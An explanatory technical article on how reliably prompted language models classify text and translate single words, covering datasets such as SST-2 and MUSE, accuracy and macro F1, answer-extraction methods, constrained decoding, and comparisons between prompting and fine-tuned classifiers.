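# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting for text classification and word translation: how reliable it is

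## What zero-shot and few-shot prompting are, and the tasks they are tested on

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and users can use it for other tasks by describing or setting up the task in the text they supply, which is called the prompt. For example, if a prompt consists of a film review followed by "All in all, the film was", the model is likely to continue with a word such as "great" or "terrible". That word classifies the review as positive or negative without the user having to train anything.

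A zero-shot prompt states the task or gives only the input, with no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the new input. In-context learning is the model's use of these demonstrations to do the task. The word "learning" is slightly misleading because the model's weights don't change, and the demonstrations affect the output only while they are in the prompt.

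People use zero-shot and few-shot prompts for text classification, which means sorting texts into classes (positive or negative, sport or business), and for small word tasks such as naming an antonym or translating a single word. It is not obvious how far a user can rely on the answers, even though they are short and the tasks look easy.

### From a prompt to a probability

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes the probability that each token in that vocabulary comes next. To produce a longer text, the program picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. A single step is often enough for a one-word answer, so a researcher can compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative".

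Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it in a series of stages called layers. The vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the prompt, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at its own position. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step for the last token of the prompt as h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓj), where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of the multilayer perceptron, and a_(ℓj) is the output of attention head j. After the last layer, a decoder converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights,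 that training sets), has 28 layers with 16 heads each. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, researchers can also add a vector of their own and see how the answer changes.

### One task, three prompts

The same sentiment task can reach the model as a bare input, as an instruction or with demonstrations. The bare input is the review plus the start of a sentence for the model to finish:

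```
A slow film with a wonderful last hour.
All in all, the film was
```

The instruction names the task and the permitted answers:

```
Is this sentence positive or negative? Answer with one word.
Sentence: A slow film with a wonderful last hour.
Sentiment:
```

The few-shot version, here with four demonstrations, leaves the model to pick up the task from the pattern:

```
I laughed from start to finish. → positive
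Two hours I will never get back. → negative
The dialogue is wooden and the plot is worse. → negative
A warm and clever family story. → positive
A slow film with a wonderful last hour. →
```

Word tasks take the same three forms:

| Form | Antonym | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Bare input | hot → | dog → |
| Instruction | Give the opposite of the word "hot": | Translate the word "dog" into French: |
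| Four demonstrations | big → small, early → late, rich → poor, open → closed, hot → | house → maison, bread → pain, milk → lait, night → nuit, dog → |

"Cold", "chaud" and "hotter" are all sensible continuations of the prompt "hot →", so the prompt alone does not identify a task. Todd and colleagues used bare inputs of roughly this kind as their zero-shot condition. GPT-J got 5.5% right on average over six word tasks, including antonyms and English–French translation. They had kept only test words that GPT-J answered correctly after ten demonstrations, so it scored low because the prompt didn't specify the task, not because it lacked the knowledge.

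Researchers use the term "zero-shot" differently. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, define the zero-shot setting as an instruction in natural language with no demonstrations. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, test both instruction prompts and bare prompts, which they call "minimal" or underspecified. A zero-shot score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of prompt produced it.

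### Fine-tuning, instruction tuning and GPT-3

Fine-tuning, the older way to turn a language model into a classifier, changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled data for one task. This takes a lot of data. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT (a small Google model from 2018 that encodes text rather than continuing it) and two related models on 47,144 labelled sentences for a sentiment task and 120,000 news items for a topic task. A few-shot prompt for the same tasks needs only a handful of labelled examples. But a prompted model has to get the classes from the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model has them built in. Brown and colleagues list the usual complaints about fine-tuning: every new task needs a new dataset, and the model may learn quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

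Instruction tuning also changes the weights, but it does so to make a base model follow requests, usually by training it further on many tasks at once. Before this training, a base model has only learned to continue text, and it may well continue a request with another request. Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023), in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models*, wrote different prompts for two related models of these kinds. The base model mT5 had learned to fill gaps in text, so they gave it a sentence with a gap where the translation belonged. They could ask its instruction-tuned version, mT0, a plain question of the form "How do you say this word in French?" Chat assistants are instruction-tuned models. Todd and colleagues ran their experiments on base models, so their results may not carry over unchanged to chat assistants.

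Few-shot prompting became a standard method with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown and colleagues presented in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model, and its prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, it averaged 71.8 points with 32 demonstrations per task. A version of BERT fine-tuned on 125,000 examples scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

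Few-shot GPT-3 roughly matched an ordinary fine-tuned model but did much worse than the best one. Its appeal was that it needed no training for the specific task. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but Pecher and colleagues observe that many studies of text classification still rely on its prompts.

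### The usual datasets

Researchers mostly test these prompts on a small number of public datasets.

| Task | Dataset | Input | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | A sentence or phrase from a film review | positive, negative |
| Topic | AG News | The headline and opening of a news story | world, sports, business, science and technology |
| Emotion | ISEAR | A short account of an emotional experience | shame, joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear, guilt |
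| Antonym | Word pairs such as good → bad | One word | Any word |
| Word translation | MUSE | One word | Any word of the other language |

SST-2 dates from 2013, AG News from 2015 and ISEAR from 1994. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, still uses SST-2 and AG News, along with a different emotion dataset that labels each tweet with its dominant emotion. The test items have been public for years, and Pecher and colleagues caution that models may have been trained on them, which would inflate the scores.

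Todd and colleagues took 2,398 antonym pairs from a 2017 collection, using only words that are a single token. When a word had more than one antonym, as "simple" did with "difficult" and "complex", they asked GPT-4 to choose one and checked the choice by hand. Because only one answer is accepted for each word, some valid antonyms are marked wrong. Word pairs like these remain a common test of in-context learning. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, uses pairs such as happy → sad and hello → bonjour.

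Researchers call word translation bilingual lexicon induction, which means producing a dictionary between two languages by machine. Much of this research relies on MUSE, a set of word lists for 110 language pairs. Each test list holds 1,500 words, and according to *word2word* (2019) the translations came from an internal translation tool of the list's makers. The translations therefore contain errors, a criticism that *A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) repeats. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) notes that many MUSE pairs have the same word on both sides, so a system that copies its input earns points. Todd and colleagues removed cognates (words with a shared origin and similar form) before testing, which left 4,705 English–French pairs. Li and colleagues instead used the lists XLING, for eight languages, and PanLex-BLI,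 for fifteen languages with fewer resources, with 2,000 test pairs for each language pair.

All five tasks have short answers and an answer key, so a program can mark thousands of answers without human judgement. The sentiment, topic and emotion tasks each use a fixed set of labels. Random guessing scores about 50% on two equally common labels, 25% on four and 14% on seven, and a model can make errors simply by favouring one label. Antonyms and translations come from an open vocabulary. Li and colleagues follow the usual practice of taking the 200,000 most frequent word types in each language as the candidates, so random guessing scores almost zero. In these two tasks, an answer marked wrong may also be a good one that is missing from the key.

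### Four senses of "reliable"

The most familiar sense is accuracy: how often the answer matches the key.

Prompt sensitivity is the change in answers or accuracy when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing the task. Two people who want the same classification will phrase the request differently, but they should get the same labels. Pecher and colleagues measure prompt sensitivity by running ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts on each dataset and reporting the mean accuracy and its spread for each kind. The spread matters to a user who writes a single prompt, because a set of prompts that averages 80% could include one at 60% and another at 95%, and the user doesn't know how theirs compares.

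The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Programs often choose the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the program should always take the most probable token, but the output of models that run on a company's servers may still vary a little. Valdes Gonzalez ran every prompt configuration three times at temperature 0. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.25 points for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on AG News with an instruction alone. It was 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) on SST-2. These deviations are small, but two runs with the same overall score can still label individual texts differently.

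The remaining sense is confidence calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. A user can then accept the answers with high confidence and send the doubtful ones to a person. This is often hard with commercial models because, as Valdes Gonzalez points out, their interfaces typically return only the answer, or a likelihood figure that users can't compare across providers or model versions.

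One kind of reliability does not guarantee another. For example, a program that labels every review "positive" with 50% confidence is perfectly stable, consistent and calibrated when tested on equal numbers of good and bad reviews, but it is useless for telling them apart.

### How the scores work

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It can make a classifier look better than it is when one class is rare. For example, a model that correctly labels all 90 positive reviews in a set of 100, but labels 8 of the 10 negative ones as positive, has an accuracy of 92%.

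Macro F1 reveals the failure because it counts a rare class as much as a common one. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's examples that the model labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
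|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90/98 = 0.92 | 90/90 = 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Negative | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Macro F1 | | | 0.65 |

Accuracy and macro F1 are nearly equal on balanced data. For example, in Valdes Gonzalez's results on AG News, GPT-4o with only an instruction has an accuracy of 88.00% and a macro F1 of 87.93.

Word translation tests use precision at 1 (P@1), the share of words for which the model's first answer is one of the translations in the answer key. Suppose a model translates four English words into French. It gives "chien" for "dog", "grand" for "big" and "répondre" for "answer", which are all in the key. For "car" it gives "automobile", but the key has only "voiture". P@1 is 3/4, or 75%, although a French speaker would accept all four answers. *Lost in Evaluation* (2019) defines the more general P@k, which counts a word as correct if any of the model's top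 k answers is in the key.

Scoring rules can also be too lenient. When a correct answer spans several tokens, Todd and colleagues check only the first, so a wrong French word that begins with the same token as the right one would count as correct.

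## How an answer is read from the model

A language model gives a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and a user can turn these into a label in two ways. In label-probability scoring, a program runs the prompt through the model once and picks the label word with the highest probability. In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and the program searches it for a label. The two methods can yield different labels from the same model and prompt, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

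### Comparing the label words

Let x be the prompt and L the set of label words. The predicted label is the word in L with the highest probability of coming next:

ŷ = argmax_{y ∈ L} P(y | x)

This always returns a valid label, even with a base model that would never write the label on its own. But the formula doesn't account for how large the probabilities are. Suppose the prompt is a film review followed by "All in all, the film was", and the next token is "positive" with probability 0.0004 and "negative" with probability 0.0003. The program picks "positive", although the two words together hold only 0.07% of the probability and the rest belongs to continuations such as "great", "boring" and "a". If the program rescales these two probabilities to sum to 1, it reports 57% positive and 43% negative, which looks like an ordinary, slightly unsure answer.

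Pecher and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, assigned the labels probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-31 when given bare prompts. Some prompts with low label probabilities still gave high accuracy, so the ranking of the labels can be informative even when their probabilities are tiny.

### Surface form competition

The right answer can lose because its probability is split among several wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option, and leave less for "whirlpool bath" than for "puddle". In the film example, "great" and "wonderful" take probability from "positive" in the same way.

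Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral text from the same task, x_domain:

ŷ = argmax_{y ∈ L} P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much more likely the prompt makes the answer. For the film review, x_domain could be "All in all, the film was" with no review before it. Suppose "positive" then has probability 0.0008 and "negative" 0.0002. The review halves the probability of "positive" (a ratio of 0.0004/0.0008 = 0.5) and raises that of "negative" by half (0.0003/0.0002 = 1.5), so the answer changes to "negative".

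Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 without demonstrations. For GPT-3 it helped a lot with sentiment and hardly at all with news topics (accuracy in %):

| GPT-3 parameters | SST-2, raw | SST-2, corrected | AG News, raw | AG News, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 53.7 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 54.5 | 80.0 | 64.2 | 57.4 |
| 13 billion | 69.0 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
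| 175 billion | 63.6 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 74.7 |

Synonyms may not explain the gains, because with a fixed set of labels the division also removes any standing preference for one label, which is a form of label bias. Holtzman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of competition between wordings with COPA, a dataset of two-way questions about causes and effects. They reversed each question, so that the model scored the same sentence after each of the two options and no wordings competed. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw probabilities, accuracy should have risen. Among the four GPT-3 models, it stayed at 68.4% for one, rose from 75.8% to 76.8% for another, and fell from 79.2% to 79.0% and from 85.2% to 83.6% for the other two. Holtzman and colleagues still conclude that competition is the main cause, and suggest that the reversed questions read less naturally.

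*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for when competition between synonyms can change the answer. The test adds up the probabilities of all the options and subtracts the total from 1. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, no regrouping of synonyms can change the winner. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the answer cannot change. In the film example, the remainder is 0.9993 and the gap is 0.0001, so it could.

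Listing the options in the prompt is a simple remedy. With the options listed and two demonstrations, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers of the instruction-tuned models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. But listing the options didn't always improve accuracy, and two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, did best without them. The correction by mutual information generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend the correction for base models when the prompt omits the options. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend listing the options and not using the correction. They tested only multiple-choice questions whose options change each time, so the advice may not apply to tasks with fixed labels. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* raises a related worry, that the options can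 sway a model's choice more than the question does, and proposes a score that isolates the question's effect.

### Answers of several tokens

Many labels and most dictionary words take more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Each extra token multiplies the product by at most 1, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. A common fix is to average the tokens' log probabilities, but this can favour long answers instead.

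Suppose a model reads a news story and gives the label "sports", a single token, a probability of 0.20. For the label "science and technology", it gives 0.25 to "science", 0.8 to "and" and 0.9 to "technology". The product of these three is 0.18, so "sports" scores higher. Averaging the logarithms instead is equivalent to taking the cube root of 0.18, which is about 0.56. The score for "sports" stays at 0.20, so "science and technology" now scores higher. Most of its lead comes from "and" and "technology", which were very likely to follow "science".

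In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) avoid this by scoring only the tokens where labels diverge. They arrange the labels as a tree in which "very positive" and "very negative" share the branch "very" and then split. In the news example, only the first token counts, and "science and technology" wins by 0.25 to 0.20. They tested eleven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. With plain-text answers, every scoring rule averaged 72.3% accuracy across the nine models compared. The main benefit of scoring only the diverging tokens was speed, with 88% to 96% fewer model steps on the three datasets with the most labels. Replacing each label with a single letter was faster still, but average accuracy fell to 66.7%.

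Checking only the first token of a translation, as Todd and colleagues did, can be too lenient or too strict. The French for "shoe" is "chaussure" and for "sock" is "chaussette". If the tokenizer splits both after "chauss", a model that translates "shoe" as "chaussette" is marked correct. A model that answers "la chaussure" is marked wrong because its first token is the article. The most probable first token also may not begin the most probable word. If "chauss" has probability 0.5, split evenly between two words, each word has probability 0.25, which is less than that of a one-token word with probability 0.4.

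### Searching the model's text

A chat assistant's first token is often not part of its answer, since a reply may open with "Sure" or "The sentiment is". *My Answer is C* (2024) compares first-token probabilities with the written answers of instruction-tuned models to multiple-choice questions, and finds that the probabilities are a poor guide to the written answers, especially on sensitive topics, where the model may refuse. The follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), finds that the written answers are also more robust to changes in the questions. The two methods were about equally robust only for Mistral, whose first tokens agreed with its text.

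Given a bare prompt, base models often continue the review instead of labelling it, and Pecher and colleagues found that generation scoring then frequently did no better than random guessing. They also found that wrapping the prompt in a model's chat format helped generation scoring but hurt label-probability scoring. A sensible default is to compare label probabilities for a base model and read the generated text for a chat assistant.

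Reading the text needs rules. Pecher and colleagues convert the reply to lower case and look for each label as a separate word. If they find exactly one, that is the answer, and anything else counts as a failure. Some possible replies to a sentiment prompt show how this works out:

| Reply | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| The sentiment is positive. | positive |
| Positive about the cast, negative about the plot. | failure: two labels |
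| Mixed. | failure: not on the list |
| I can't assess this text. | failure: refusal |
| This is not a positive review. | positive, which is wrong |

The case in the last row is the most troublesome because no error appears. Labels can also overlap. If the answer is "very positive", a program that looks for "positive" first will find the wrong label, so Cook and Song search for the longest label first.

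Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared methods of extracting answers to multiple-choice questions with human judgement and found that the usual methods often underestimate the models. A second language model can extract the answer from the reply instead. Pecher and colleagues decided against this because the second model could add its own biases, and a manual check had suggested that string matching did little harm. Molfese and colleagues also write that a strict format makes the answer easier to extract but leaves the model less room to reason.

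Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, show how much damage a strict format can do. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, sort 900 texts from a set of election misinformation into six kinds of manipulation, such as "conspiracy" and "trolling". With each prompt, the model classified every text six times at temperature 1.0, giving 5,400 classifications. The zero-shot prompt defined the six categories and asked for a label, a colon and a short explanation. The few-shot prompt added two examples per category, and a third prompt gave fuller definitions, guiding questions and one example per category. The table shows how many texts ended up without a usable label.

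| Failure | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Examples with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Parsing error | 0 | 337 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 126 | 31 |
| Total | 13 | 476 | 44 |

Madhavan and colleagues report that few-shot prompting produced 38 times as many failures as zero-shot prompting, 70.8% of them parsing errors. The figure of 38 comes from dividing the rounded failure rates, 52.9% and 1.4%, but the counts give 37. Many of these failures came from the program that read the replies. For instance, it rejected "Classification: Conspiracy" because of the extra word before the label. It also rejected "None", which is a reasonable reply to a harmless text because all six categories are kinds of manipulation.

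The examples alone can't explain the failures, since the third prompt also had examples and caused no parsing errors. It is also unclear how failures were counted. A text was supposed to fail only if none of its six runs gave a valid reply, yet one of the published failures is a text that five of six "annotators", apparently the runs, had labelled correctly. The result comes from one model, one subject and one few-shot prompt, so it is a good reason to inspect rejected replies but weak evidence against using demonstrations. Recent models rarely fail this way on zero-shot prompts. Cook and Song found unreadable replies in 0.22% of cases for the smallest Gemma 4 model (Google, 2026) and 0.01% for the largest they tested.

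### Restricting the output to a list

Constrained decoding prevents invalid labels altogether. At each step, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the rest by their sum, Z:

P_C(t) = P(t) / Z if token t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this cannot lower the probability of generating the correct answer if the answer is on the list and the prompt, the required format and any reasoning stay the same. Z is never more than 1, so at every step the correct answer's probability stays the same or grows.

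The constraint also raises the probabilities of the wrong answers on the list. In the film example, it raises "positive" from 0.0004 to 0.57 and "negative" from 0.0003 to 0.43, and their order doesn't change. For one-token labels, picking the most probable allowed token is the same as label-probability scoring. The constraint also forces a label onto texts that fit none, so the list should include an option such as "none of these".

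Constraining the output has little effect on accuracy in practice. Cook and Song measured an average accuracy of 72.4% with free output and 72.3% with constrained output. When they asked for JSON, a format with named fields that programs can read, the figures were 72.3% and 71.5%. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports larger distortions in small models on mathematics and logic problems, and better results when the model drafts an answer freely before the constraint applies. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in the prompts and formats that researchers compared.

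### Reasoning models and hidden probabilities

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps may mention every label on the list. The program should therefore search only the final answer. Label probabilities are harder to interpret here because they depend on the reasoning R that comes first:

P(y | x) = Σ_R P(R | x) · P(y | x, R)

A single run gives the label's probability after one piece of reasoning. Another run might produce different reasoning and a different label, so estimating the overall probability takes several runs.

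Nguyen and colleagues let models reason freely and constrained only the answer. They tested this on puzzles and mathematics, not classification. In one task the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required exactly four letters. This constraint raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and from 86.8% to 89.9% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Using a second call to a model to extract the answer nearly doubled the number of tokens, whereas switching to constrained output within the same reply added fewer than 15.

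Commercial services differ in how many of these probabilities they return. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, note that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for at most the five most probable tokens at each position, and that Google's Gemini returned none at the time. A label with probability 0.0004 would probably not make the top five. Thelwall and Yang had GPT-4o mini grade 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4, then found the grade in each reply and read the probabilities at that position. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by these probabilities, brought the results slightly closer to expert assessments of the articles' departments. Asking the model to state a percentage for each grade made the results substantially worse.

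A user who can't get label probabilities can run the prompt repeatedly and count the labels. Cook and Song drew ten replies per text at temperature 0.5 and took the majority label. Accuracy was the same as with a single reply, 72.4%, but the share of votes was a weak guide to which answers were right. When a correct answer was compared with an incorrect one, the correct answer had the larger share about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. With label probabilities, the figure was about 76%. Ten votes can express confidence only in steps of about 10%, and at a low temperature all ten replies may well agree on a wrong label.

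## How accurately prompted models classify text

Accuracy varies widely by task. With no solved examples in the prompt, good models of 4 to 12 billion parameters make few mistakes when sorting product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, but they misclassify more than 70% of sentences from party manifestos when choosing among 56 policy categories.

### Twenty-two datasets without labelled examples

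Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 public English datasets and used none of the labelled examples to train or choose a model. Seven are prompted language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Each received the text and a lettered list of label descriptions, and the letter it gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The table gives the best prompted model for each kind of task, with macro F1 averaged over the datasets of that kind. The last column gives the best model overall, a reranker.

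| Task | Datasets | Best prompted model | Macro F1 | Qwen3-Reranker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 6 | Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Topic | 11 | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Intent (what the writer wants) | 3 | Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Emotion | 2 | Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| All | 22 | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.67 | 0.72 |

A reranker is a model for search. A search engine quickly collects candidate documents, and the reranker then scores each one for relevance to the query and sorts them. To make it classify, Aarab used the text as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. For each pair, Qwen3-Reranker-8B judges whether the description fits the text, and its score is

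P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The classifier chooses the label with the highest score. It runs once per label, so assigning one of 77 possible labels to a message to a bank takes 77 runs, whereas a prompted model needs one.

Qwen3-8B is from the same family as the reranker and about the same size, but it averages 0.66. The reranker's lead must come from its extra training in judging relevance, from scoring the labels one at a time, or from both. The lettered list may also lower the prompted models' scores, since replacing label names with letters lowered accuracy in Cook and Song's tests. The bank messages have 77 labels, far more than the alphabet has letters, and on them Qwen3-8B scored 0.39 and the reranker 0.69.

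Topic classification is the only task where prompting scores higher overall, and that lead comes from seven of the eleven "topic" datasets. Those seven consist of two-way questions that aren't really about topic, such as whether a comment is insulting or whether a summary is faithful to its article. On them, Mistral-Nemo averages 0.78 and the reranker 0.70. On the four datasets with real topics, Mistral-Nemo averages 0.53 and the reranker 0.60.

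Model size alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen3-4B averages 0.65, while the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini both average 0.43. Llama scores only 0.51 on long film reviews from IMDB, which is about chance, yet it matches Qwen3-8B on the 77 kinds of bank message and scores higher on a dataset with 32 emotions, 0.37 to 0.24. Llama can therefore presumably distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and it more likely fails to match its classification to the right answer letter. If so, a different prompt might help a lot.

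Even the best prompted model, Mistral-Nemo, has a failure of this kind. It scores 0.95 on the IMDB reviews but 0.54 on short snippets of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where Qwen3-4B scores 0.87. An average over 22 datasets hides this failure and would badly mislead a user who works only with short reviews.

The ranking of the models doesn't depend much on the datasets. Aarab repeated the comparison on eight English tasks from another benchmark, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. Embedding models are an alternative to large models. They turn the text and each label description into vectors and pick the label whose vector is nearest to the text's. The best one averaged 0.62 with only 434 million parameters.

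### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Someone who already has thousands of labelled texts can fine-tune a small model instead of prompting. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine prompted models with classifiers fine-tuned from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages. The prompts contained a task description and label definitions but no labelled examples.

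The outcome depended on the task. For the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, with three labels, the classifier had learned from 13,000 labelled sentences, and still only GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small DeepSeek model did consistently worse. For the genre of web pages (8 labels), the topic of news stories (17) and the topic of parliamentary speeches (22), the fine-tuned classifiers beat most of the prompted models. Averaged over all 14 test sets, the order was:

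| Model | Average rank out of 10, English only | South Slavic only | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.33 | 2.55 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.36 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 4.67 | 2.82 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.33 | 3.55 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.00 | 8.73 | 8.79 |

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and each model ran only once on each test set. The South Slavic genre sets have only 80 texts each, and their makers had removed difficult examples, which probably makes the fine-tuned classifier look better than it is. Switching from English to South Slavic languages lowered the prompted models' macro F1 by only 2 to 7 points on sentiment and 3 to 10 points on parliamentary topics.

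Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the labels. In their view, sentiment is a broad notion that a model already has, whereas genres and topics follow written guidelines that a classifier can learn from examples. This is plausible, but it fits the news topics less well, because that classifier learned from labels that a language model had assigned. Training on such labels is a useful compromise. A large model labels a sample, and a small model learns from it and labels the rest. The small model took 0.02 seconds per parliamentary speech, against 0.6 to 1.4 seconds for most prompted models and 5.5 for GPT-5.

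Prompting did worse on reports of political violence. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) tested how well models assign incidents from the Global Terrorism Database to nine attack types. An incident can have more than one type, and accuracy counts it as correct only if the model assigns exactly the right set. Three of the models were fine-tuned on 170,623 incidents from before 2017. ConfliBERT had also been trained on conflict-related writing in general, Confli-mBERT was built on a general-purpose successor to BERT, and ConflLlama was built on Llama. The table compares them with three commercial models on 2,000 later incidents. All rows except accuracy are F1 scores.

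| | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | ConflLlama | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 75.8% | 72.9% | 65.9% | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| Macro F1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Assassination | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
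| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were even less accurate, at 31% to 52%, although they scored slightly higher on "Unknown", at 0.12 to 0.17.

Meher's conclusion that no prompted model matches any fine-tuned one holds for accuracy but not for macro F1, on which Gemini 3 Flash scores slightly higher than Confli-mBERT. One reason is Gemini's score of 0.77 on hijackings, the highest of all nine models. The sample contains at most about a dozen hijackings, so classifying a couple of them differently could change that score considerably.

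Meher also calls the prompts zero-shot, but the prompt in the paper's appendix contains five solved examples, so it is few-shot in the usual sense. None of the examples is labeled "Unknown". The models also had to return probabilities that summed to 1, which is awkward when an incident involves several attack types.

Fine-tuning Confli-mBERT cost only 5 to 15 dollars of computing time. The labelled incidents, which other people had spent decades collecting, were the larger expense. Prompting is much more attractive to a researcher who starts with unlabelled reports and would have to pay for labels before fine-tuning.

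Thelwall and Yang found no consensus in earlier comparisons on when prompting or fine-tuning works better. One study suggested that GPT-4 needs no fine-tuning for tasks with few categories, while another found that fine-tuned small models beat larger prompted ones on such a task. Thelwall and Yang suspect that some of these disagreements are noise, because the differences between models are often within the margin of error.

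None of these scores is a reliable guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Aarab tested models only up to 12 billion parameters, Meher tested the lighter commercial models, and the newest model in the South Slavic comparison was GPT-5. Stronger models should misread fewer texts, but some errors come from the labels. GPT-5 ranked barely above the older GPT-4o, which suggests that misreading isn't the only source of error.

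### What makes a task easy or hard

A prompted model's only guide to what a label means is the label's name and whatever the prompt adds. Prompting works well when the everyday meaning of the label matches the rule the annotators followed. An Amazon review counts as positive if its author gave the product a high star rating, which is close to what most people would assume. The best prompted models score 0.94 on these reviews. Reports of bombings tend to contain words such as "bomb" and "detonated".

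Financial PhraseBank, another dataset in Aarab's collection, contains sentences from financial news and uses "positive" differently, to mean good for the company's future performance. An investor might call "The firm will close two plants to cut costs" positive, even though it sounds like bad news. The best prompted models score 0.75 on this dataset. It also has a third label, "neutral", so the unusual meaning of "positive" probably accounts for only part of the drop.

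Residual classes, which collect whatever fits nowhere else, are an extreme case of this mismatch. The name "Unknown" gives almost no information about which incidents human coders put in that class. Meher's prompt told the models to use it for vague or unclear descriptions, but the coders seem to have used it for many incidents that read like ordinary armed assaults. Even ConfliBERT, despite its training, labelled 1,717 of the 4,328 "Unknown" incidents in the full test set as armed assaults.

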